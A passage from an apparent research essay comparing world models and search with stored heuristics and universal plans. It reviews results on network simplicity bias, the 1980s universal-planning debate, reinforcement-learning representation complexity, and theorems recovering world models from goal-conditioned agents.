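In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) made the dispute about short programs more precise by measuring the preference for simplicity directly. They gave a ten-layer network 100 million random settings of its weights and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs each setting produced. Each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, one for every possible input, and they scored its complexity by how well Lempel–Ziv compression, the kind used in zip files, could shorten that string. The probability that a random setting produced a given function fell exponentially with the function's complexity.

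Starting from larger random weights weakened this bias. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but complex functions are so much more numerous that together they were more likely. The bias affects what networks learn. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, networks with the weaker bias made far more mistakes on the rest when the true function was simple.

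However, this isn't clearly a bias towards short programs. Lempel–Ziv compression looks for repeated patterns, and a short program can produce output in which it finds none. For example, the next turns from a path-finding program on an irregular map might look complicated by this measure even when the program and map are short. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) criticizes an earlier study that used the same measure, concluding that treating the bias as a stand-in for a universal preference for short programs "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful".

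Three years after the exchange with Vendrov, Bushnaq returned to the volume argument in *From SLT to AIT* (2025), which considers an idealized learner that starts with all weight settings equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. Each solution gets a penalty of −log₂(v) bits, where v is the share of weight space filled by settings that behave almost identically to it. A solution that fills 1/1,024 of the space has a penalty of 10 bits. The learner's total error is at most the error of any chosen solution plus that solution's penalty in bits, plus a small tolerance for each example. The same form of guarantee holds for learning over programs, with program length in place of volume.

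It is still unknown whether the two measures of complexity agree. Bushnaq expects one direction to hold, since a program can simulate a network. The compression argument needs the other direction: every short program that runs within the available time and memory must also fill a large volume of weight settings. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. It might hold for networks that can simulate a general computer, but in an attempted proof for transformers that write out intermediate steps, programs kept filling less volume than their length would predict. The argument has another gap because ordinary training only approximates the ideal learner, as the earlier post *Proof idea* notes.

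On Vendrov's crux, the link between small weights and short programs, there is now a theorem for one class of networks. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same block over and over, with an ever-growing working memory and weights of fixed precision. Let K be the length of the shortest program for a function, ‖θ‖² the sum of the squared weights and δ the smallest step between allowed weight values. As K grows,

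smallest ‖θ‖² / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K,

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The logarithm arises because the position of each nonzero weight in the network carries about log₂ K bits of information. If the formula were exact at that size, a million-bit program would need about 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size.

For these networks, the smallest weights correspond to the shortest program, so Vendrov's contrast between the two largely disappears. But the networks can loop any number of times, so a slow search is not penalised. The theorem also describes only the best possible network, not the one training will find. When Musat looked at very wide networks with randomly drawn weights, either almost none had small weights or almost all never produced output, which is a problem for applying the volume argument to this setting.

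Ordinary networks have a fixed number of layers, and for them the evidence points to a different kind of simplicity, small circuit size. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) analyses residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. It relates a specially weighted sum of the parameters to the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates the same function. Minimizing that sum guarantees a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible size. A circuit has no loops, so a step that is written once in a program and repeated 200 times has to appear 200 times in the circuit. Jacot therefore expects small circuits to do worse than short programs on tasks where the program's run time is much longer than its description.

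Search is usually such a task, but enough goals can still make it worthwhile. In the earlier example of a city with 10,000 junctions, a circuit could search by spreading outward from the destination, one junction further each round, until it has covered the whole city. If this takes 200 rounds, with ten logic gates per junction in each round, the circuit has 20 million gates and works for every destination. If a table of turns takes one gate per stored bit, each destination adds 20,000 gates, and search breaks even at 1,000 destinations instead of 28. These rough figures compare search with plain tables rather than with the smallest possible circuit, so they don't refute the conjecture of Hubinger and colleagues. They do suggest that a limit on computation raises the break-even number without necessarily removing it.

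Developers could also deliberately add pressure for short descriptions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) constructs training objectives for transformers that reward short descriptions and are guaranteed to approach the best possible compression in the limit. According to the paper, no one had shown such a guarantee for earlier measures of this kind.

Without such an objective, the pressure may weaken as networks grow. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially as they widened the network's layers, so larger networks may need more goals before a shared model beats separate heuristics. Adding tasks had the opposite effect. The training time before a network switched from the general strategy to memorizing grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

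## The universal planning dispute: storing an answer for every situation

In the road-map count, the table for one destination took only 20,000 bits, because the driver's junction was the only part of the situation that mattered. Suppose 20 of the city's roads may each be open or closed on a given day, and the driver knows which. A table that covers every combination needs 2²⁰ versions, about a million, which take about 21 billion bits when written out in full. The map needs only an added list of the 20 roads, about 290 bits, and the search skips the closed ones. Break-even depends on h, the size of the heuristic for one goal. When h is 21 billion bits, the map is smaller even for a single destination.

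But most of those million tables would be nearly the same, so the true h depends on how much one can compress them. Researchers in classical planning argued over this in the late 1980s. A classical planner receives a starting state, a goal and a description of what each action requires and changes. It searches for a sequence of actions from the start to the goal.

### A reaction for every situation

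A fixed sequence of actions can fail when something unexpected happens. The patent *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* gives a benchmark problem in which a robot arm has to build a tower of blocks, A on B on C, while a baby knocks blocks down. If the plan is "put B on C, then put A on B" and the baby knocks B off C after the first step, the second step builds a tower without C at the bottom.

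Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a different kind of plan. The planner receives a goal but no starting state, so it has to supply a reaction for every anticipated situation. For the tower, such a plan could get C onto the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, first moving any block in the way to the table. After each action, the robot looks at the blocks and does the first of these steps that still needs doing. If the baby flattens the tower, the robot carries on from wherever the blocks lie, without replanning.

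A finished universal plan of this kind is a stored heuristic for one goal, since the planner has done all the comparing in advance.

### Ginsberg's count

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. By comparing the number of possible plans with the number of small circuits, he argued that such functions are generally too large to store.

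An agent with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, if every combination of readings can occur. If it acts through a switches, each on or off, there are 2^(a × 2ⁿ) different plans. Now take circuits made of g gates with two inputs each. There are 16 kinds of gate, and each gate input and each switch can take its signal from any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of such circuits is therefore at most

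16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a).

With 20 sensors and one switch, there are 2^1,048,576 plans but only about 2^1,012,000 circuits of 30,000 gates, so fewer than one plan in 2^36,000 fits into a circuit of that size. With 40 sensors, even 15 billion gates are too few for nearly all plans. Coarser actions don't help much, since the switch in this example already decides only whether to act.

The counting argument applies to a typical function, and a useful plan might be far more regular than that. Ginsberg accepted this in principle but doubted that it happened often. In chess, shifting one piece by one square can make an entirely different move best. If a baby keeps moving someone's blocks, that person might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is.

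Better sensors can make a plan smaller, but they may only move the planning into the sensors. Ginsberg's example is the fruitcake problem, in which a robot has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson, another planning researcher, wrote a universal plan for it, but only by assuming sensors that report how much of the word is in place and which block to move next. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now", and the plan would be trivial because whatever computes the sensor's output had done the planning.

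The count also limits the planners Ginsberg favored. A computer running a planner is a collection of gates too, so it cannot compute most functions from situations to actions either. Ginsberg recognized this problem and answered it with an intuition that people solve problems by working out what to do in a predictable world, and that a machine should be able to do the same. The case for search therefore rests on a second assumption, that the world's regularities help a planner more than they help to shorten a table, and the count does not support that assumption.

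Ginsberg also reached a fairly modest conclusion, that an agent can prepare for all the reasonably likely situations as long as it can make a new plan in the others.

### Caches and visual markers

Schoppers's answer, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), argued that universal plans store reactions for whole classes of situations. This uses more space but reduces the average time needed to choose a response. Schoppers rejected relying entirely on either computation or storage, but defended using more storage.

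The system in Schoppers's dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), combined a world model and search with heuristics. It started with a description of what each action does, which in most situations let the robot find something to do by searching, though its choice might come too late or be quite wrong. The planner then gradually added rules as advice. In a rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg accepted storing plans as a cache of earlier planning results, but distinguished this from specifying an action for every situation. The remaining disagreement was over whether a plan that covered every situation could ever be small.

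*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) responded with the example of Pengi, a system David Chapman and Philip Agre had built to play a video game without making plans. Ginsberg had included Pengi in the criticism. Chapman pointed out that the counting argument applies to any computation with many inputs. It would also show that vision is impossible, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an astronomically large circuit. Vision is feasible because images have structure, and because a visual system can keep some information from one moment to the next instead of recomputing everything.

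Chapman's program, Blockhead, solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies whatever stack is furthest to the right, and Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, arrangements. A circuit of 152 gates controls a simple visual system that can place a few markers on the scene and move them. The circuit receives information only about the marked spots, such as the letter on a block or whether two markers coincide.

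Blockhead first drops a marker on any block, walks it down to the table and then jumps it to the right until there are no more blocks, which puts it at the bottom of the stack to copy. The visual system finds another block with the same letter and puts a second marker on it. A third marker moves from there to the top of the pile. If the second and third markers are on the same block, that block is free. If they aren't, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the block is free, Blockhead puts it in place, and another marker tracks the top of the copy. Blockhead then moves the first marker up one block and repeats the routine until that marker is over empty space.

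Blockhead has no world model and never predicts what a move will lead to, yet it acts correctly in every arrangement. Chapman argues that almost everything in a world model would be irrelevant to the job, since a robot can dig out a block without identifying the blocks on top of it.

The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which Chapman let read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of from pixels. Ginsberg's complaint about Nilsson's sensors therefore partly applies here too. But finding a block or following a stack upwards is useful for many tasks, whereas Nilsson's sensors served only one. A designer can build these visual routines once and use them in many heuristics.

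Blockhead also handles many goals. The stack to copy is part of the scene, so a new word needs no additional storage, and Blockhead is in effect a goal-conditioned policy for every possible stack. A shared world model can't save storage compared with a rule like this, however many words people ask for.

The rule works partly because Blockhead only has to find some sequence of moves that reaches the goal, which is easy in a blocks world. Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, and Blockhead doesn't try. Chapman also admitted that Pengi's architecture is poor at solving problems, as opposed to getting around in the world, and that many tasks require plans.

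### How variables shrink a plan

Five years later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) worked out how large universal plans become. Ginsberg's count assumes that every combination of sensor readings is possible. In a blocks world, most combinations are impossible, because a block that is on B cannot also be on C. If only w situations can occur, the average plan size grows as w / log w.

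That is still far too much. A world of N blocks has about N^N situations, or 10 billion for ten blocks. But Schoppers's universal plans grew only as N³, which is 1,000 for ten blocks, although their actual size also depends on a constant factor.

The difference comes from variables. Without them, a plan needs a rule such as "if D is on B and B has to be clear, move D to the table" for every ordered pair of blocks, which makes 90 rules for ten blocks. With variables, one rule is enough: "if some block x is on y and y has to be clear, move x to the table." The robot looks at the table to find out which block is x, so the plan can leave out the blocks' positions. Blockhead's markers work the same way, since each marker stands for whichever block it is on.

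Schoppers also gives a general estimate. Let p be the number of preconditions of each action, v the number of those preconditions that introduce a new variable, and b the number of objects each variable could stand for. The expected size of the plan then grows as

(w / log w)^(1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v)).

Picturing the plan as a tree helps explain the exponent. Each action branches into the conditions that must hold before it. With variables, each action has p branches. Without them, every precondition that introduces an unknown object splits into b versions, giving p + (b − 1)v branches. The difference compounds at each level. With three preconditions, one new variable and ten objects, the tree has 12 branches per action without variables and three with them. Using variables would then shrink a plan of a billion rules to about 9,500.

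If no precondition introduces a variable, the exponent is 1 and there is no reduction in size. By this estimate, stored rules are therefore better suited to problems where the same few relations hold between many interchangeable objects. Road junctions in an irregular city suit them poorly, because "take the second road on the left" is right at one junction and wrong at the next.

### Small, fast and complete

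Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, found that neither side of the debate had settled the matter formally. They added the requirement that a universal plan be *sound*, meaning that it outputs only actions that are possible in the current state and reports success exactly when the goal holds. The weakest kind of completeness they considered requires that following the plan reaches the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable. They called a plan small if its size and working memory grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the domain's description, such as its square or cube, and fast if the time it needs to choose an action is limited in the same way.

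A complete plan that is fast but not small is easy to make. A planner finds the first action of a shortest plan from every state and stores these actions in a decision tree. With 30 yes-or-no facts, choosing an action takes 30 questions, but the tree has 2³⁰, or about a billion, entries.

It is just as easy to make a universal plan that is small but slow, by storing the description of the domain together with a planner. In each state, the planner finds a shortest route to the goal, outputs the first action and forgets the rest. It needs little memory because it can explore candidate plans one action at a time without writing out a whole plan, but it may need exponential time. This kind of universal plan is a world model with search that replans after every step.

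The planner has to find shortest plans. Suppose a robot must open a door next to a light switch. "Flip the switch, then open the door" is a valid plan whether the light is on or off. A robot that replans after each step and gets this plan every time will flip the switch forever.

Jonsson and colleagues proved that no universal plan can be small, fast and complete in all domains, even in the weakest sense, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a planning domain. A 3-SAT puzzle is a set of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and a solution is a setting of the n variables that satisfies every clause. In the planning version, the robot can set each variable once, to true or false, and then tick any clause that this setting satisfies. The goal is always to have all 8n³ possible clauses ticked, and those not in the puzzle start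 out ticked. The goal is reachable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a small, fast and complete universal plan for this one goal would solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables quickly.

3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems where the task is to decide whether a solution exists and a fast program can check any proposed solution. It is harder to decide whether there is a move that wins against every possible reply, and harder still when the problem adds a further move, then another reply. The polynomial hierarchy arranges these problems in levels, and most theorists believe that the levels never stop getting harder, though nobody has proved it. Karp and Lipton had proved that if small, fast circuits could solve 3-SAT, the hierarchy would stop at its second level, so that every problem with more moves would reduce to one with two.

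The theorem shows that the h of a fast heuristic can grow faster than any polynomial for a single goal. The difficulty comes from the number of starting situations, as each plan is short, with at most 8n³ + 2n actions. In *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson describe a reactive plan as a store of one action sequence for every state from which the goal is reachable, which can be compact only if those sequences share enough structure. Blocks-world plans share a lot of structure, but the solutions of 3-SAT puzzles apparently don't, and Jonsson and colleagues note that Schoppers's variables cannot change this.

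But the theorem applies to every mechanism, including a search program that must finish in polynomial time, so an agent that must act quickly gains nothing on these puzzles by replacing its table with a planner. In domains where shortest plans are quick to find, the planner is itself small, fast and complete. According to *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, many classes of planning problem either can be solved in polynomial time or, on standard assumptions, require exponential time, so there may be few cases in between.

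Jonsson and colleagues also tried a policy of wandering at random until the robot reaches the goal, which requires no stored answers or search. It works in domains where every action can be undone. The rule takes little memory and each choice is fast, but the expected number of steps can approach the number of states times the number of transitions between them. In their experiments, neither this method nor Graphplan, a standard planner, was consistently faster.

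### Simple rules with complicated values

An agent may also store a value function, which can be much larger than the rules of its environment. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compared the two using circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates.

Their simplest example amounts to a row of n lamps. Each action toggles two lamps, and choosing the same lamp twice changes nothing. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step on which all the lamps are off. A lamp's next state depends only on its current state and whether the action includes it, so a shallow circuit can predict all the lamps in parallel. A single layer can compute the reward by checking that every lamp is off.

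The value of a state is harder to compute. An action changes the number of lit lamps by two or not at all, so if that number is odd, it stays odd and the lamps can never all go off. The value is therefore positive exactly when the number of lit lamps is even. A classic theorem shows that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot determine whether the number of ones in their input is odd or even.

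But an agent can act well without knowing the value. "Switch off the first two lamps that are on" is an optimal rule whenever success is possible, and a shallow circuit can compute it. With more layers, a small circuit can also compute whether the value is positive. For 1,024 lamps, 1,023 two-input gates in ten layers are enough. The exact value depends on how many lamps are lit, and counting them takes more gates, but only a few per lamp. This example is therefore weak evidence about how large a heuristic must be.

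Zhu and colleagues prove a similar gap for a broader family of environments, but *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* calls it modest, since ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers can compute those values too. The later paper's 3-SAT environment, mentioned in the road-map count, has a larger gap, and this one does affect the policy. The agent first chooses whether to give up, for a reward of 0.5, or to try the puzzle. If it tries, it sets the variables one by one and receives 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. Predicting one step only involves changing a single variable or checking all the clauses in parallel. But trying is the best first action exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so choosing the first action is as hard as 3-SAT. With 30 variables, an exhaustive search would check about a billion settings.

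The same paper constructs an environment in which only the value is hard to compute. The state contains a logic circuit, and each action computes the output of one gate. The agent gets its reward if the final gate outputs 1. A shallow circuit can choose the best next gate, but finding the value at the start requires knowing the final output. Computing that output is P-complete, so it probably can't be done in a few parallel steps. An agent that stored the policy directly would avoid this difficulty.

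These results show only that environments with the gap exist, and the examples are artificial. Zhu and colleagues left open whether a randomly sampled environment would usually show the gap. If every possible transition function is equally likely, Ginsberg's count implies that it would not, because a random transition function itself needs an enormous circuit. The question is therefore only interesting for environments with simple rules. *Rethinking* extends its construction to every NP-complete problem, which gives a very broad family of examples but doesn't show how common such environments are among those an agent is likely to meet.

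Zhu and colleagues tested five simulated robot tasks, including a hopping leg and a four-legged "ant". They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to predict transitions, rewards and optimal values. In all five tasks, the relative error was much larger for the values than for the transitions or rewards. The comparison probably overstates the world model's advantage, because a simulated robot moves very little in one time step and a network that copied the current state would be nearly right. The "optimal" values were themselves estimates from a trained agent. The experiment also didn't measure how hard it was to fit the policy, which is the relevant comparison for a robot that stores only its actions.

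## Two theorems on why many possible goals require a world model

The counts of bits and gates compared a world model only with particular alternatives, such as tables of turns or circuits of a given size. They don't rule out a cleverer policy that serves every goal without a model. Two theorems limit that possibility by showing what information an agent must have about its environment, whatever its design, if it can handle enough different goals.

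### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In their proof, the regulator receives the system's state S and produces a response R, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of Z, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

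For example, a thermostat might face mild and cold days equally often. On mild days the room always ends up at 20°C. On cold days one setting gives 20°C and another gives 17°C. If the cold-day setting is chosen by coin toss, the room is at 20°C three quarters of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the thermostat always uses the first setting, the entropy is zero. In any given state, an optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. It might still choose at random between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby rule this out as unnecessary complexity. The regulator's response is then a fixed function of the system's state, and they call any such function a model.

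That is a very weak sense of "model". If one setting were best in all weather, a thermostat stuck on that setting would count as a model of the weather. Wentworth also objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original theorem doesn't prove what its title claims, and note that artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their jobs with no apparent model. They prove instead that if an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment, updated by sensor readings. But the observer has to supply part of this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.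 The theorem is so general that it gives no reason to expect more of a model in an agent with many goals than in a thermostat.

### A summary made before the question

Wentworth's repair adds a delay between receiving data and choosing a response. The regulator first receives some data X and keeps only a summary M. A second message Y then specifies which "game" the regulator has to play, meaning which responses are available and how well each one does in each state of the system. The regulator must choose a response using only M and Y. Wentworth requires the choice to be optimal in every game and the summary to hold as little information as possible.

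The proof depends on the *posterior*, the probabilities that the regulator should give to the system's possible states after seeing the data. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the best response is the same in every game, so the smallest summary doesn't distinguish them. If they lead to different posteriors, the summary has to distinguish them when the best responses differ in at least one possible game. Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if it contains such a game for every pair of different posteriors. With a sufficiently rich set, the smallest summary distinguishes two sets of data exactly when their posteriors differ, so it is the posterior, possibly with different labels.

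Suppose the delivery robot reads the maintenance notices each morning and works out the probability that the lift will be running that afternoon. This probability is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, equally often. At noon someone offers the robot a ticket that pays 1 if the lift is running, which is worth buying when the probability is higher than the price. If the price is always 0.5, the robot only has to remember whether the probability was above 0.5, which takes 1 bit.

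| Possible prices | Probabilities the summary must separate | Bits in the summary | Bits for one stored answer per price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.3 from 0.6 and 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, and the two high ones | 1.5 on average | 2 |
| 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 | all four | 2 | 3 |
| 100 prices, including these three | all four | 2 | 100 |

The summary stops growing after the third price because it already holds everything the notices reveal about the lift. Storing the answers separately takes one more bit for each price. As with the road tables, this count overstates the storage needed, because the hundred answers can come in only four patterns and a good code would also store them in 2 bits.

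The number of games matters less than their variety. With a hundred games at different prices between 0.31 and 0.59, the robot would still need only 1 bit, since all those prices divide the four probabilities in the same place. But a single game can require both bits if the robot has to state a probability and is penalized by the square of its error, because its best answer is then the posterior.

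The result also assumes that the agent must play perfectly. With a 1-bit summary, the robot can't tell 0.1 from 0.3, so at a price of 0.2 it breaks even on average on those mornings whether it buys or not. A robot with the full summary would buy on the 0.3 mornings and gain 0.1 each time, or 0.025 averaged over all mornings. An agent that can accept a loss that small can keep a coarser summary.

The "model" in this theorem is a belief about the state of a system, not a set of transition rules. However, the proof allows S to be the floor plan itself, and the smallest summary would then be a belief about the whole building. The possible games would have to be rich enough to separate any two such beliefs.

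The online essay *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* criticizes this whole family of results, including Wentworth's, as simple corollaries of the fact that a probability distribution is the smallest complete summary of the information in data. It adds that an agent with one fixed utility function only has to model the utility, so an agent with a good value function has little need for a model of the environment. A commenter who mentions having an "own version" of the theorem, evidently Wentworth, fully agreed with this criticism of the original theorem and partly agreed with it for the repair. The point about a fixed utility is correct and appears in the first row of the table, but it is much weaker when the agent must discard its data before it learns what it will be asked to do.

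### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues derive transition probabilities directly from flexible behaviour. They assume a finite environment with fixed probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that can also use the history so far. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has *failure rate* δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.04, the agent has to succeed at least 76.8% of the time.

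Their first theorem states that for n > 1 the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and n = 50, the error is at most √(0.5 / 47.04), or about 0.10. At depth 5,000 it is at most about 0.01, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times the depth. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 5,000, its behavior still reveals each probability to within about 0.03.

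For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If something happens one time in a hundred, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.02, so the agent may behave as if the event were impossible.

The proof uses either-or goals and infers probabilities from the agent's first move. Suppose a push opens the storeroom door with probability 0.7, and a robot will make ten separate attempts. The robot meets its goal if it starts with action a and then succeeds at most k times, or if it starts with action b and then succeeds more than k times. With k = 6, the first option has a 35% chance and the second 65%, so a good agent starts with b. With k = 7, the first option has a 62% chance, so a good agent starts with a. The tester raises k from zero until the agent switches to a, which happens at k = 7, and estimates the probability as 7/10.

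The first action commits the robot before it has pushed the door even once, so it has to know the odds already. With a less competent agent, the switching point can still be located, but less precisely. With δ = 0.5, an option is acceptable if its chance is at least half that of the better one, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

These goals are bets on a transition probability, like the tickets on the lift. Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it, and one for the result. The opening action adds one more, so ten attempts have depth 21, and depth 50 covers about 24 attempts.

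When every action has a certain result, P(1 − P) is zero and so is the error. An agent with any failure rate below 1 never picks an impossible option over a certain one, so a single attempt settles each question. In the city of 10,000 junctions, a tester could ask which half of the junctions a given road leads into, then keep halving the remaining list. Fourteen questions identify one neighbour, and 560,000 recover the whole map. That is close to the 531,500 bits that the neighbour lists took, which is expected because each answer carries at most one bit.

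### Deep goals count for more than many goals

Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that can handle every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only about n either-or goals for each transition. At a given failure rate, the accuracy of the recovered model depends on the depth of those goals, not on how many other goals the agent can handle.

The second theorem concerns goals that the agent must achieve with its next action, by landing in one of a set of target states. In an environment with 20 states there are 2²⁰ such sets, about a million. An agent can be optimal for all of them, from every starting state, and its choices still place no limit on any single transition probability, because it only needs to know which action gives the best chance. For example, pushing a door is better than pulling it whether the chances of success are 10% and 9% or 90% and 89%.

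Such an agent knows something about its environment, because its choices show that pushing is at least as good as pulling. But it could store a ranking of actions for each target and never hold a probability. By contrast, about two dozen either-or goals with up to 24 attempts determine the same probability to within about 0.1. "Enough goals" is therefore a misleading way to put the case for a world model, since a few deep goals about each transition require one but even a million shallow goals may not.

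An agent also needs to know less to pursue new goals than to adapt to changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents that adapt to many changes in the environment must learn a causal model. Suppose a warning light and a lock always change together in one step. The transition probabilities describe how often each combination occurs, which is enough to plan for any goal, but they don't show whether the light controls the lock. A robot would need to know that only if the environment changed, for example if someone cut the wire to the light.

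### Recovering a model in a small environment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible results. Their agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from the results, and planned with it. There were ten agents for each amount of experience. A simplified version of the extraction procedure then queried the agents at depths from 10 to 600, with access to their choices but not their models.

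With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. With 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. There are 100 state-action pairs, so 500 steps give an average of only five visits to each. Deeper questions measure the agent's beliefs more precisely, but they can't correct errors in those beliefs.

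All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell roughly with the square root of the depth that an agent could handle at an average failure rate of 4%, as the guaranteed bound does. This is good evidence that the extraction works even when an agent with a low average failure rate fails completely at some goals. But these agents planned with an explicit model from the start, so the claim that agents trained without a model acquire one rests on the theorem alone.

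### Models that are accurate only in places

In *World Models in Pieces*, a paper at the same conference a year later, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption of even competence. They prove that if a policy chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, and is not perfectly optimal, it exceeds any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent sub-goals does only about 37% as well as possible on the whole sequence.

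This weakens a claim by Richens and colleagues that an agent with any fixed failure rate below 1 reveals an arbitrarily accurate model once the goals are deep enough. Only optimal agents of this kind can keep such a rate at every depth. The objection doesn't affect the bound at a given depth, such as 50 or 5,000, and it doesn't cover policies that remember history, which the original theorem allows.

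Lu and colleagues replace the general guarantee with a separate one for each transition on which the agent passes a test. For δ below 0.5 the error is then at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and n = 50, this bound is about 0.02, compared with 0.10 from the original theorem. The comparison slightly favors the new bound, because n here counts attempts, and each attempt counts as two sub-goals in the original. At n = 5,000 the new bound is no longer better, because its second term doesn't shrink with depth and keeps it at about 0.011. The test also requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is useful for auditing an agent in a known environment but of little use for discovering an unknown one.

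A 625-cell maze had a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed. The agent planned its routes on its own incomplete model. It reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route, but it moved erratically on the way to the pen and paper and often got stuck in loops. A model can evidently be good enough for the goals an agent usually encounters and wrong elsewhere. Similarly, a network can predict taxi routes well without a coherent map of the streets.

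Lu and colleagues also prove that an agent's behaviour can mislead an observer who assumes the agent is competent. If a policy does badly on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would do well. The observer might then infer the transition rules of that environment instead of the real one.

### Random agents and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Allowing random choice makes the result somewhat less precise, and the failure rate must be below one half. This limit is needed because exactly one of the two options in an either-or goal will come true, so an agent that picks between them by tossing a coin succeeds at least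 half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about the world.

The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals set no time limit, so a robot that can't see where it is can wander at random until it reaches the storeroom door and pushes it. It only has to get the first action right, and for that it needs to know the odds. "Deep" goals of this kind therefore require very little skill at navigation. The same is true in the original setting, where the agent can take as long as it likes to return to the door between attempts.

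Cifuentes acknowledges limits to the theorem. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Speed matters in most practical tasks, including the road-map example, so it is uncertain how far the theorem applies to them.

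Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, avoid part of the difficulty by recovering a model of what the agent will observe instead of a model of the hidden states. They assume that a tester can reset the environment and recreate the same history, so they can question the agent repeatedly from the same position. The tester can also accept a position close to the intended one, which adds a small, bounded error but cuts the number of trials exponentially.

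Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals combine many cases like "exactly seven successes in ten", which alone covers 120 different orders of success and failure. The new proof needs only two sequences at a time, a run of successes and a run of failures. An optimal robot choosing between one failed push at the storeroom door, with probability 0.3, and three successful pushes in a row, with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, picks the three successes. If the choice is between one failure and four successes in a row, with probability 0.240, it picks the failure. These two choices are enough to place the probability of success between about 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't act at random, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original bound.

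### Knowledge without search

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right in the sense that an agent with the required competence must have learned the transition probabilities in some form, but it could have learned them through a model-free training method. They state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model and leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan.

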